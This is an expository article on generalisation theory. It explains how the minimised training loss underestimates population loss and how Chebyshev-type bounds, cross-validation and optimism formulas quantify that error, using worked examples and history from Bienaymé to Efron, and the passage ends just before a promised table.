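# The finite-sample training loss: how it biases a learned model and how concentration bounds control the error

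## The training loss as a sample average

In supervised machine learning, a program fits a predictor to a finite set of examples, each pairing an input with its output. The input might be the floor area and location of a house, and the output its sale price. Training adjusts the predictor to make its average error on those examples small. This average is called the training loss. People who use the predictor care about its average error on houses outside the set, which nobody can compute exactly because it depends on an unknown distribution. Generalisation theory studies how far apart the two averages can be.

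The training loss is an average over a random sample, and probability theory has had tools for such averages, such as Chebyshev's inequality, since the nineteenth century. These tools apply directly to a predictor chosen before seeing the sample. But training uses the sample to choose the predictor, and much of the later theory deals with that dependence.

### Population loss and training loss

Write X for the input and Y for the output, a real number, and suppose that the pair (X, Y) follows a probability distribution P. A predictor is a function f that turns an input into a guess f(X). Its population loss is its squared error averaged over P:

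L(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²] = ∫ (y − f(x))² dP(x, y).

Squaring the error is partly a convention. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and justify it by noting that the mean squared error equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the error. A small mean squared error therefore means that the error has a small mean and varies little. The definition requires Y² to have a finite mean.

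The training data are n independent draws from P, written (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ), and the training loss is

L_n(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))².

Training searches a class F of candidate predictors. F might contain all straight lines, or all the functions that a neural network of a given size can compute as its weights vary. The learned predictor f̂ is the member of F with the lowest training loss, or whichever member the training algorithm returns.

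In the 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik presented this substitution of a computable average for an unknown integral as a general principle of induction, with least squares and maximum likelihood as instances. He called it empirical risk minimisation, which is still the standard name, and "risk" and "empirical risk" are common synonyms for the population loss and the training loss. He also asked under what conditions L(f̂) approaches the lowest population loss in F as the sample grows, and how fast.

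The two losses are closer relatives than the formulas suggest. Let P_n be the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each training example. Drawing from P_n means picking one of the n examples at random. Statisticians, among them van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, treat the training loss as the population loss with P_n in place of P:

L_n(f) = ∫ (y − f(x))² dP_n(x, y).

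The integrand is the same and only the distribution has changed. This is Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an integral by averaging the integrand at random points. Cucker and Smale (2001), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning*, list it as one of their elementary cases of learning from a sample. In their textbook version, the integral is over a cube and the sampling distribution is known, so the estimate can be improved by drawing more points. In learning, the distribution is unknown and more data are often unavailable.

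If the predictor f is chosen before the data are drawn, its training loss is an unbiased estimate of L(f). Each example has distribution P, so each term (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² has mean L(f), and so does their average. This holds even for n = 1 and does not require the examples to be independent. Independence affects how widely the average varies around L(f).

### Noise plus distance

For the squared loss, the population loss splits into a part that no predictor can remove and a part that measures how wrong the predictor is. Let m(x) = E[Y | X = x] be the conditional mean of the output given the input, also known as the regression function. Write the error as

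Y − f(X) = (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − f(X)),

then square it and take the mean. Two squared terms appear, along with the cross term 2E[(Y − m(X))(m(X) − f(X))]. To evaluate the cross term, hold X at a value x. The factor m(x) − f(x) is then a constant, and Y − m(x) has mean zero by the definition of m. The cross term is zero at every x, hence zero overall, and

L(f) = σ² + ‖f − m‖²,

where σ² = E[(Y − m(X))²] is the irreducible noise and ‖f − m‖² = E[(f(X) − m(X))²] is the squared L2 distance from f to m. Cucker and Smale make this their first proposition. The same calculation appears in Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, where it shows that the regression function is the best predictor in mean squared error. Their examples also show how much σ² depends on the task. The parity of a string of bits follows from the string with certainty, so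 σ² = 0. A recorded speech sound may leave its own classification ambiguous, and then σ² is positive however good the predictor.

The class F may not contain m. Let f_F be a member of F with the lowest population loss. Its squared distance from m, ‖f_F − m‖², is the approximation error, and more data cannot reduce it. For example, if X is uniform on [0, 1], Y equals X plus noise of mean zero, and F contains only constants, then the best constant is 1/2 and the approximation error is 1/12. Enlarging F can reduce this error, but as Cucker and Smale note, with n fixed it typically widens the gap between the learned predictor and the best one in F.

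The training loss has an expansion of the same form. With εᵢ = Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ) for the noise in example i,

L_n(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ² + (1/n) Σᵢ (f(Xᵢ) − m(Xᵢ))² − (2/n) Σᵢ εᵢ (f(Xᵢ) − m(Xᵢ)).

On a finite sample, the last term is generally not zero. For a fixed f, it is positive on some samples and negative on others, and its mean over samples is zero. For a learned predictor, the mean need not be zero.

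### The generalisation gap and the excess loss

Two differences measure how well training has gone. The generalisation gap, L(f̂) − L_n(f̂), compares the loss of a single predictor f̂ under P and under P_n, and can have either sign. The excess loss, L(f̂) − L(f_F), compares the losses of two predictors, f̂ and f_F, under P and is never negative.

Papers use "generalization error" for different quantities. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) uses it for L(f̂), whereas *Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors* (2023) uses it for the gap between L(f̂) and the training loss. Test error minus training loss only estimates this gap, because a test set is also a finite sample.

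A small example shows how much the gap and the excess loss can differ. Let X be uniform on [0, 1] and let Y be 11 or 9 with equal probability, independently of X. Then m(x) = 10 everywhere and σ² = 1. Let F contain every bounded function on [0, 1]. The best predictor in F is then the constant 10, with population loss 1. Suppose a sample of 100 examples contains 52 elevens and 48 nines, so the sample mean of Y is 10.04. The table compares four training rules on this sample, where "memorise" means to return Yᵢ at each training input Xᵢ.

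| Training rule | Training loss | Population loss | Gap | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always return 0 | 101.8 | 101 | −0.8 | 100 |
| Return the sample mean | 0.9984 | 1.0016 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Memorise, and return the sample mean elsewhere | 0 | 1.0016 | 1.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Memorise, and return 0 elsewhere | 0 | 101 | 101 | 100 |

A predictor can be useless even when the gap between its training loss and population loss is small. Always returning 0, for example, gives a gap of less than one per cent of the loss. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* makes the same point with an untrained neural network, whose error is about equally large on the training set and the test set. By contrast, a predictor that memorises the data and returns the sample mean elsewhere has a training loss of zero, far below its population loss, but its population loss is within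 0.2 per cent of the best possible.

Both memorising rules minimise the training loss over F, but their population losses are 1.0016 and 101. They differ only at inputs outside the sample, and the training loss does not depend on predictions there. With a class this large, minimising the training loss does not determine which predictor the algorithm returns, and the predictor's quality depends on how the algorithm chooses its predictions outside the sample.

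An identity connects the two differences:

L(f̂) − L(f_F) = [L(f̂) − L_n(f̂)] + [L_n(f̂) − L_n(f_F)] + [L_n(f_F) − L(f_F)].

The last bracket has mean zero, because f_F depends on P and not on the sample. So the expected excess loss equals the expected gap plus the expected value of L_n(f̂) − L_n(f_F). Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, start their analysis of a popular training algorithm from this decomposition and call L_n(f̂) − L_n(f_F) the optimisation error. Perfect optimisation usually makes this error negative rather than zero, because an exact minimiser has a training loss no higher than that of f_F, and usually lower. In the table L_n(f_F) is exactly 1, so for the rule that memorises and returns the sample mean elsewhere, the two terms sum to 1.0016 − 1 = 0.0016.

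For an exact minimiser, then, the expected excess loss is at most the expected gap, which is one reason why so much of the theory concentrates on the gap. Another is that the training loss is observable, so any upper bound on the gap gives a computable upper bound on the population loss, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out. However, a proof that the gap is large would not show that the predictor is poor, since the table includes a case with a large gap and a tiny excess loss.

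### Using the same data twice

The training loss of a fixed predictor f is right on average, but the proof of this does not apply to the learned predictor f̂. The proof takes the mean of (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² over the draw of example i while holding f fixed, and f̂ depends on example i.

The last term in the expansion of the training loss subtracts twice the average product of the noise εᵢ and the predictor's deviation from m. A search for low training loss therefore favours functions that deviate from m in the same direction as the noise, since they make this term large. In the extreme case, the predictor memorises the training data, so f̂(Xᵢ) − m(Xᵢ) equals εᵢ, and with σ² = 1 and noise of ±1 the three terms are 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. On a fresh example the noise is unrelated to f̂, so the corresponding product has mean zero and the reduction disappears. The training loss of a predictor that minimises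 it is therefore too low on average, by an amount statisticians call the optimism.

*Generalization Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms via the Worst-Case Data-Generating Probability Measure* (2023) writes the gap as a difference between two integrals of the same loss and shows that it shrinks to zero as the statistical distance between P_n and P does. With a continuous input, however, P_n puts all its weight on n points to which P gives probability zero, so under a strict enough measure of distance the two distributions never get close. The memorising rules get their zero training loss on these same points. A small gap requires only that P_n and P give similar averages for the loss functions that F can produce, and whether they do depends on how rich F is.

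The average squared error of f̂ on examples held out of training is an unbiased estimate of L(f̂), because f̂ does not depend on those examples. Holding them out leaves fewer examples for training, and the estimate is no longer unbiased once someone uses it to choose between models. The lecture notes *Basics of generalization theory* acknowledge that an experimenter with a held-out set does not need generalisation theory to estimate the gap. They say the theory's purpose is instead to explain how the choice of architecture, algorithm and training data makes the gap small.

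### Two meanings of bias

The word "bias" has been standing for a property of a loss estimate: L_n(f̂) is biased if it differs on average from L(f̂). Statisticians also apply the word to the learned function. Fix an input x and imagine repeating the training on many independent samples of size n. The learned function is biased at x if the average of the resulting predictions f̂(x) differs from m(x). Geman and colleagues split the expected squared distance from the regression function accordingly:

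E[(f̂(x) − m(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − m(x))² + Var(f̂(x)),

where the mean and variance are over training samples. The derivation again adds and subtracts a mean, this time E[f̂(x)], and again the cross term vanishes.

Neither kind of bias implies the other. The rule that always returns 0 is a fixed function, so its training loss is an unbiased estimate of its population loss. The value in the table is 0.8 too high, but other samples give values that are too low. The function itself is biased, because its prediction is 10 too low at every input, whatever the sample. Now consider the rule that memorises the data and returns the sample mean at all other inputs. At any new input, its predictions average 10 over repeated samples, with variance 1/100, so the function is unbiased. But its training loss is always 0 while its expected population loss is 1.01, so the training loss underestimates the population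 loss by 1.01 on average.

Geman and colleagues illustrate the same tension with a curve measured at 100 evenly spaced inputs, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. Joining the measurements gives a function that is unbiased at the measured inputs, with variance 0.04. Its training loss is zero, but its expected mean squared error on a second set of measurements at the same inputs is 0.08, half from the new noise and half from the old. Smoothing the curve lowers the variance, but it flattens sharp peaks and valleys, which biases the function, and it raises the training loss above zero. A smoother fit can therefore have a training loss closer to its error on new measurements even though the function is more biased.

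## The loss of one fixed predictor (1853–1949)

The training loss L_n(f) of a predictor f chosen in advance equals the population loss L(f) on average, but on any one sample it is somewhat too high or too low. An inequality from the 1850s, with a proof of a few lines, bounds the probability of a large error.

### Averaged errors and random points

In 1837 Poisson introduced the name "law of large numbers" for the tendency of averages to stabilise over many trials. In 1846 Pafnuty Chebyshev objected that Poisson's argument gave no bound on the error after a finite number of trials, and he supplied one for counts of successes. A bound for averages of more general quantities arose from a dispute about least squares, the method of fitting equations to observations by minimising the sum of squared errors. Laplace had argued that the method suits observations whatever the probability law of their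 errors, and Cauchy disputed this before the Paris Academy of Sciences in August 1853.

Bienaymé (1853), in *Considérations à l'appui de la découverte de Laplace*, defended Laplace using the fact that the variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances. An estimate that gives each of n errors a weight of order 1/n therefore has a variance of order 1/n, and its typical deviation from the mean is of order 1/√n. Bienaymé used the same fact against Gauss, who had called the mean square an arbitrary measure of precision that any other even power could replace. Bienaymé replied that, for a sum of many independent errors, the mean fourth power is close to three times the squared variance and the higher even powers likewise reduce to powers of the variance, so starting from fourth powers still leads to studying the variance.

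Chebyshev (1867) proved in *Des valeurs moyennes* that the average of N independent quantities lies within (1/t)√V of its expected value with probability greater than 1 − t²/N, where V is the average of their variances and t is any positive number. The quantities may follow different distributions. In the biographical article *Bienaymé, Irenée-Jules*, Seneta compares this proof with Bienaymé's. Bienaymé treated the sample mean as a single random variable, as textbooks do now, while Chebyshev gave a longer argument for discrete variables. Liouville's journal reprinted Bienaymé's paper directly before Chebyshev's in 1867. Chebyshev credited Bienaymé with the method in *Sur les valeurs limites des intégrales* (1874), though most people still call the result Chebyshev's inequality.

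Nicholas Metropolis and Stanislaw Ulam, who worked on nuclear problems at Los Alamos, wanted numerical answers. In *The Monte Carlo Method* (1949), they considered how to find the volume of a region defined by a set of inequalities inside a 20-dimensional unit cube. Dividing each axis into ten parts gives 10²⁰ grid points, far too many to check. They proposed to draw about 10⁴ points at random and count the share that satisfies the inequalities, and they expected the answer to be right "within a few per cent". The share is a sample average whose expected value is the volume, just as L_n(f), for a fixed predictor f, is a sample average whose expected value is L(f).

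### Two short proofs

Chebyshev's inequality follows from a simpler one that bears the name of his student Andrey Markov. Let Z be a random quantity that is never negative and has a finite mean, and let a be a positive number. Markov's inequality is

P(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[Z]/a.

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning: The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves Markov's inequality by comparing Z/a with an indicator that equals 1 when Z ≥ a and 0 otherwise. Z/a is at least 1 when the indicator is 1, and at least 0 when the indicator is 0. So the indicator never exceeds Z/a, and its mean, P(Z ≥ a), cannot exceed the mean of Z/a.

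Now let W be any random quantity with a finite variance. The deviation |W − E[W]| is at least ε exactly when (W − E[W])² is at least ε². The squared deviation is never negative and its mean is the variance of W, so Markov's inequality with a = ε² gives Chebyshev's:

P(|W − E[W]| ≥ ε) ≤ Var(W)/ε².

Seldin applies Markov's inequality to the chance of eight or more heads in ten flips of a fair coin. The mean number of heads is 5, so the bound is 5/8. The variance is 2.5 and eight heads is 3 above the mean, so Chebyshev's inequality gives 2.5/9, or about 0.28. The true probability is 56/1024, or about 0.05. Both bounds are valid but loose, because they must hold for every distribution with the same mean or variance.

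### From the inequality to a sample size

For the fixed predictor f, write Zᵢ = (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² for its squared error on example i. The training loss is the average of Z₁, …, Zₙ, and its mean is L(f). Each Zᵢ has variance v(f), the loss variance, which for now is finite. Because the examples are independent, the covariances between different Zᵢ are zero, and

Var(L_n(f)) = (1/n²) · n · v(f) = v(f)/n.

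Chebyshev's inequality with W = L_n(f) then gives

P(|L_n(f) − L(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ v(f)/(nε²).

To keep the right-hand side at or below a chosen failure probability δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ v(f)/(δε²)

examples. Equivalently, for a given n, the error is at most √(v(f)/(nδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Chebyshev's statement of 1867 becomes the same formula on setting δ = t²/N. Halving the error takes four times as many examples, and so does cutting the failure probability to a quarter.

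Metropolis and Ulam were most interested in problems in which particles set off branching chains of further particles. They wrote that the probability of an error due to a finite sample seemed very difficult to estimate precisely, but they needed such an estimate to match the sample size to the accuracy they wanted. For independent draws, the formula lets one choose the sample size in this way if one knows v(f) or an upper limit on it.

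Some losses have a bounded variance whatever the distribution of the data. One example is the classification loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Bloch (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Learnability*, bounds its variance by 1 and derives n ≥ 1/(δε²). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that requires 200,000 examples. The variance is never above 1/4, which reduces the requirement to 50,000. The squared loss has no such bound unless the outputs and predictions are bounded.

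Chebyshev's inequality requires a large sample when the failure probability δ is small. Wong (2023), in *Concentration*, compares it with a tail bound for normally distributed data. At 99 per cent confidence, Chebyshev's inequality puts the average within 10 standard errors of its mean, and the normal bound within about 3.25. At a failure probability of one in a million, the same formulas give 1,000 and 5.4. Chebyshev's own bound of 1846, which applies only to counts of successes, was far sharper than his inequality. For an event of probability 0.6, odds of 1,000 to 1 that the observed frequency is within 0.02 of that probability require 12,242 trials under the 1846 bound and about 600,600 under Chebyshev's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives a similar kind of reduction in sample size for every bounded loss, but with some unbounded losses the average strays from its mean almost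 as often as Chebyshev's inequality allows.

### Why dimension and parameter count drop out

Neither the number of input variables nor the number of parameters in f appears in the bound. Once f is fixed, each example contributes a single number, Zᵢ, and the proof uses only the independence, mean and variance of these numbers. A neural network with a billion parameters turns an example into one squared error, just as a constant predictor does. A random sample only has to estimate the average of one function well, whereas a grid has to cover the input space, and its number of cells multiplies with every added dimension.

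Dimension can still affect the variance. In the volume problem, let p be the true volume. Each random point counts as 1 with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the relative error of the estimate from n points is at most √((1 − p)/(pnδ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For p = 1/2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 4.5 per cent, in line with the "few per cent" that Metropolis and Ulam expected. But the largest ball that fits inside a 20-dimensional cube fills only about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube's volume, so 10,000 random points will almost certainly all miss it, giving an estimate of zero. Metropolis and Ulam avoided such cases by assuming that the volume was not vanishingly small.

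### The fourth moment of the residual

For the squared loss, the loss variance has a simple form. Write R = Y − f(X) for the residual, so that L(f) = E[R²], and define

κ = E[R⁴]/(E[R²])².

The variance of R² is E[R⁴] − (E[R²])². Substituting κ gives

v(f) = (κ − 1) L(f)².

Put this into the error bound and divide by L(f). With probability at least 1 − δ, the relative error of the training loss is at most

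√((κ − 1)/(nδ)).

The ratio κ is never below 1. It depends on the shape of the residuals' distribution, not their scale, so it is the same whether prices are in dollars or thousands of dollars. If two predictors have the same κ, the one with half the population loss also has half the absolute error in its training loss.

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and normally distributed residuals with mean zero (κ = 3), the bound is √(2/500), or 6.3 per cent. By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent terms with finite variance is approximately normal, and a normal quantity stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95 per cent of the time. Here, 1.96 standard deviations is 1.96 × √(2/10,000), or about 2.8 per cent. The approximation is accurate for this case, so Chebyshev's inequality overstates the likely error by a factor of 2.3. With the same n and δ, other mean-zero residuals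 give the following figures.

| Distribution of residuals | κ | Chebyshev bound on relative error | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely values, ±c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 1.8 | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Normal | 3 | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Laplace (double exponential) | 6 | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | infinite | none | none |

In the earlier example where Y is 11 or 9, the best constant is 10. Its residuals are ±1, as in the first row, so every sample gives a training loss of exactly 1. The rule that always returns 0 has residuals of 11 and 9, which give κ = 1.04, so its training loss is a precise estimate of its very large population loss.

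### Rare large errors

Suppose a predictor of house prices misses by 10,000 dollars on 999 houses out of every 1,000 and by a million dollars on the remaining one, perhaps a mansion. In units of 10,000 dollars, the residuals have size 1 and 100. Then L(f) is about 11, of which the mansions contribute 10, and κ is about 827. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the relative error is 128 per cent. Because this is above 100 per cent, the training loss could be zero whatever the value of L(f), so the bound gives no upper limit on L(f). Lowering the bound to 6.3 per cent, as in the normal case, would take about 4.1 million examples.

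The bound is pessimistic here too, but large errors can still occur. A sample of 1,000 houses has a 37 per cent chance of containing no mansion, and the training loss is then 1 instead of 11. The error cannot be detected from the sample. Someone who estimated κ from it would get 1 and conclude that the error was zero.

If E[R⁴] is infinite, as for the last row of the table, v(f) is infinite and Chebyshev's inequality gives no bound. The training loss still converges to L(f) as n grows, provided that L(f) is finite, but the 1/√n rate no longer follows. Because L_n(f) is never negative, Markov's inequality still applies, and it shows that the training loss is less than 20 times the population loss with probability at least 95 per cent. This bound is weak, and it only limits how far the training loss can exceed the population loss. It does not rule out the more worrying error, a training loss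 far below the population loss, as in the sample without mansions.

Cauchy objected to Laplace with an even more extreme law, now called the Cauchy distribution, under which the squared error has an infinite mean. Bienaymé showed that the average of 1,000 observations then has the same distribution as a single observation, so averaging does not reduce the error. He thought the case harmless in practice because any attentive observer would soon notice the problem, and he wrote that no maker would even put such an instrument on sale. If half of all errors were below 1 unit, one in ten would exceed 6.3 units, and the odds of meeting an error that large would be about 2 to 1 in ten observations and more than 7 to 1 in twenty. His reply works because large errors are frequent under Cauchy's law, so it does not apply to the mansions, where the variance is finite and large errors are rare enough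 to miss.

### Drawing without replacement

Sometimes the target is the average loss over a finite list of cases. A city might have records of N house sales and want the average squared error of f over exactly those sales, but be able to check only n of them. If it draws the n sales at random without replacement, each draw is equally likely to be any of the N sales, so the sample average is still unbiased. But the draws are no longer independent, because each sale can appear only once. After a sale with a large error is drawn, the remaining sales have a lower average error.

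Let v be the variance of the squared error over the N cases, with N as the divisor, and let c be the covariance between the squared errors at two different draws. Drawing all N cases always gives the same total, so the variance of that total is zero:

N v + N(N − 1) c = 0, which gives c = −v/(N − 1).

The lecture *Sampling from Finite Populations* puts this covariance into the variance of the average of n draws:

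(1/n²)[n v + n(n − 1) c] = (v/n) · (N − n)/(N − 1).

(Textbooks that define v with N − 1 as the divisor write the factor as 1 − n/N.)

When n = N, the error is zero. With n = 10,000 and N = 20,000, the factor is almost exactly one half, and the bound for κ = 3 falls from 6.3 to 4.5 per cent. With N = 1,000,000, the factor is 0.99 and the bound barely changes. So unless the sample is a sizeable share of the list, its accuracy depends on n and hardly at all on N.

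The reduction applies only to the average over the list. To estimate how f will do on future sales from the same distribution P, the city must treat the list itself as a random sample, whose average loss varies around L(f) with variance v(f)/N. Adding this to the variance from drawing n of the N cases gives v(f)/n again. Even if the city checks every record on the list, a variance of v(f)/N remains.

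### The held-out test set

A trained predictor f̂ can be treated as fixed in advance when its loss is measured on m examples held out of training, because those examples are drawn independently from P and were not used to choose f̂. The argument above then applies with m in place of n, so the held-out loss is within √(v(f̂)/(mδ)) of L(f̂) with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any number of parameters and any training algorithm, even if f̂ has memorised its training data. The warning about rare large errors still applies, because v(f̂) is unknown.

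Choosing m involves a compromise, which Seldin illustrates with the two extremes. A single held-out example gives an unbiased but nearly worthless estimate of the loss. If all but one example are held out, the estimate is accurate, but the predictor has learned almost nothing. Using the held-out examples to choose between models biases the estimate, and Seldin stresses that this is true even when they are labelled a test set.

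To check whether the guarantee applies, Seldin imagines replacing one example with a new draw from P. This leaves f̂ the same if the example was held out, but usually changes f̂ if it was a training example. The training loss is then biased, for the reasons given earlier, and the terms (Yᵢ − f̂(Xᵢ))² are not independent, because each contains f̂, which depends on all the training examples.

Chebyshev's inequality still applies to the training loss of f̂, but it only limits how far that loss is likely to fall from its own mean. For the data-memorising rules described earlier, the mean and variance of the training loss are both 0, whatever the population loss.

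## Why the minimised training loss is too low (1931–1999)

Psychologists in the 1930s encountered the bias of the training loss when they used regression to predict outcomes, such as a student's later grades, from several test scores. They judged the fit by the multiple correlation coefficient R, the correlation between the fitted and observed outputs. For a least-squares fit with an intercept, 1 − R² equals the training loss divided by the sample variance of the outputs, so for the same outputs, a higher R means a lower training loss.

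### Shrinkage on new data

In 1931 Selmer Larson wrote that R was likely to be "deceptively large". He reported that statisticians suspected a fitted equation would do worse on a second, comparable set of data, and that the drop would grow with the number of variables (passage reprinted in de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019, *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*). To investigate, Larson split an educational sample at random, fitted an equation to one part and used it to predict the other. In *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, Stone (1974) calls Larson's inferences from the size of the drop "statistically reckless", and adds that they led Wherry, also in 1931, to devise the adjusted R² that regression software still prints. Horst found a similar drop in 1941 when he tried to predict success in marriage, and its size depended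 strongly on how he had built the predictor.

By 1951 Edward Cureton had explained why the minimised training loss is too low. Least squares gives the best possible weight to everything that helps prediction in the sample, including the sampling errors. He wrote that the method "fits the errors as well as the systematic trends", and he used the word "over-fits" for this.

Statisticians of the early 1970s had two kinds of remedy. Colin Mallows and Hirotugu Akaike each added a penalty for the number of parameters. For a linear regression with d coefficients and known noise variance σ², Mallows' statistic Cp ranks models in the same order as

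L_n(f̂) + 2dσ²/n.

Akaike's criterion is the maximised log-likelihood minus the number of parameters, k. If the noise is normal with known variance σ², the maximised log-likelihood is a constant minus nL_n/(2σ²), where L_n is the mean squared training error. Maximising the criterion over models is then equivalent to minimising L_n + 2σ²k/n. Stone noted this equivalence in 1977 in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*.

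Stone's remedy was leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one example, fits the model on the rest, predicts the missing output, and repeats this for every example. Suppose again that outputs are 11 or 9 with equal probability, and that the model predicts the mean of 100 examples. The expected training loss is 0.99 and the expected population loss is 1.01. Stone's formula gives an expected leave-one-out loss of 100/99, or about 1.0101, which is slightly too high because each fit uses 99 examples instead of 100. If the statistician then picks the model with the lowest leave-one-out loss, that loss is also too low, and Stone proposed assessing it with a second layer of leaving examples out.

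### The minimum of an average

The general fact behind these observations has a proof of a few lines. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved it for decisions whose cost depends on chance, such as where to station a fleet of trucks before the day's orders arrive. The planner draws a random sample of possible days and picks the decision with the lowest average cost over them. This is empirical risk minimisation with decisions in place of predictors. In the terms used here, if f̂ minimises the training loss, then

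E[min L_n] ≤ min L ≤ E[L(f̂)],

where both minima run over the class F.

For any fixed predictor f in F, min L_n ≤ L_n(f) on every sample. The training loss of a fixed predictor is unbiased, so taking means gives E[min L_n] ≤ L(f). This holds for every f in F, including the best one, which proves the left-hand inequality. The right-hand inequality holds on every sample, because f̂ belongs to F and so L(f̂) cannot be below the minimum. Together, the two inequalities show that the generalisation gap of an exact minimiser is never negative on average.

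Mak and colleagues also proved that E[min L_n] rises, or at least never falls, as n grows. Take n + 1 examples and leave each one out in turn. The training loss of any f on all n + 1 examples is the average of its n + 1 leave-one-out training losses. A single predictor that has to serve all of these smaller samples at once cannot achieve a lower average than a separate minimiser for each, so

min L_{n+1} ≥ the average of the n + 1 leave-one-out minima.

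Each minimum on the right has mean E[min L_n], and taking means completes the proof.

For constant predictors, the expected minimum is σ²(1 − 1/n), which is 0 for one example, σ²/2 for two, and 0.99σ² for a hundred. Mak and colleagues attribute the low values to "inside information", because the minimiser, unlike the best predictor, only has to suit the sample and not every case that might arise. The proof requires finite means and an exact minimum, but F may be any set of predictors, finite or infinite, convex or not.

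In learning terms, Mak and colleagues used the theorem to estimate how far a given predictor is from the best in its class. Minimising the training loss on many separate batches of data and averaging the minima gives an estimate of E[min L_n], which lies below min L. The given predictor's loss on held-out data estimates its expected loss, which is at least min L. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives an upper estimate of the excess loss. Both estimates are averages of independent terms, so ordinary confidence intervals apply. Mak and colleagues used 30 batches for each of four planning problems, including one from telecommunications with about 10⁷⁰ possible scenarios. The estimate of the excess loss is too large on average because it includes the bias of the minimum, and larger batches are needed to tighten it.

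### A thousand equally good predictors

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. To see how large the bias can be, suppose that Y is always 0 and that each input consists of 1,000 independent standard normal numbers. Let predictor k return the k-th number. Every predictor then has population loss 1 and loss variance v = 2, and the predictors' errors are independent.

With n = 1,000 examples, each training loss has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/1,000), or about 0.045. The lowest of 1,000 independent normal values is on average 3.24 standard deviations below their mean, which here gives 0.855. Averages of squared errors have a slightly thinner lower tail than the normal distribution, which raises this to about 0.86. The selected predictor still has a population loss of exactly 1. Chebyshev's inequality is valid for each predictor taken singly, and a training loss of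 0.86 is very unlikely for any one of them, but the lowest of the 1,000 losses is usually about that.

The minimum training loss falls slowly as the number of predictors increases. With a million predictors, it would be about 0.80. Predictors in a real class tend to make similar errors on the same examples, so the minimum is less extreme than it would be for independent predictors.

### The covariance formula

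For a squared loss, Bradley Efron expressed the bias exactly in terms of the covariance between each output and the prediction at the same input. DATASCI 415's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning* credits him with coining the term "optimism" for this bias.

Hold the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ fixed and let only the outputs Yᵢ be random. Write ŷᵢ for the learned prediction f̂(xᵢ), and let Yᵢ′ be a second, independent measurement at the same input. The optimism is the expected average of (Yᵢ′ − ŷᵢ)² minus the expected average of (Yᵢ − ŷᵢ)². For a single example the difference is

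(Yᵢ′)² − Yᵢ² − 2Yᵢ′ŷᵢ + 2Yᵢŷᵢ.

The first two terms have equal means and cancel. The new output Yᵢ′ is independent of ŷᵢ, so the mean of their product is E[Yᵢ]E[ŷᵢ]. What remains is 2(E[Yᵢŷᵢ] − E[Yᵢ]E[ŷᵢ]), which is twice a covariance. Averaging over the examples,

optimism = (2/n) Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, Yᵢ).

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, call the terms of this sum "self-influence". If the predictor is fixed in advance, ŷᵢ does not vary, so the optimism is zero. A predictor that memorises the data has ŷᵢ = Yᵢ, so each covariance is σ² and the optimism is 2σ². This matches the earlier curve through noisy measurements, whose expected error on a second set of measurements was twice the noise variance.

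The derivation does not depend on how the fitting rule works, so the rule need not minimise anything. But it concerns only new outputs at the training inputs. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that it assigns the same optimism to every predictor that fits its training data exactly, whether its predictions between the training inputs are sensible or erratic.

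### Linear regression with 50 coefficients

Let A be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs, with linearly independent columns. Least squares gives the coefficients β̂ = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀY and the fitted values ŷ = ΠY, where Π = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. If the noise terms are independent with variance σ², then Cov(ŷᵢ, Yᵢ) = σ²Πᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries of Π add up to d, as one can check by moving the last factor Aᵀ to the front, which leaves the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) unchanged and turns the product into the d × d identity matrix. Hence

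optimism = 2dσ²/n,

which is the correction in Mallows' statistic. It holds even if the true regression function m is not linear.

Suppose m is linear, with d = 50, n = 200 and σ² = 1. The best possible population loss is 1. The fit removes the part of the noise that lies in the 50 directions it can reproduce, so the expected training loss is σ²(1 − d/n) = 0.75. On new outputs at the same inputs, the expected loss is 1.25. Both expected losses differ from the best possible loss by 0.25, with the training loss below it and the loss on new outputs above it.

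New inputs raise the loss further. The coefficients have covariance matrix σ²(AᵀA)⁻¹, so estimation error adds σ²xᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹x to the expected loss at a new input x. For normally distributed inputs with mean zero, this term averages σ²d/(n − d − 1), which is 50/149 here. The expected population loss is therefore about 1.34, and the optimism is 0.59 instead of 0.50. Patil and colleagues use this formula to measure the complexity of other models. With n = 200 and σ² = 1, the formula gives the following expected losses.

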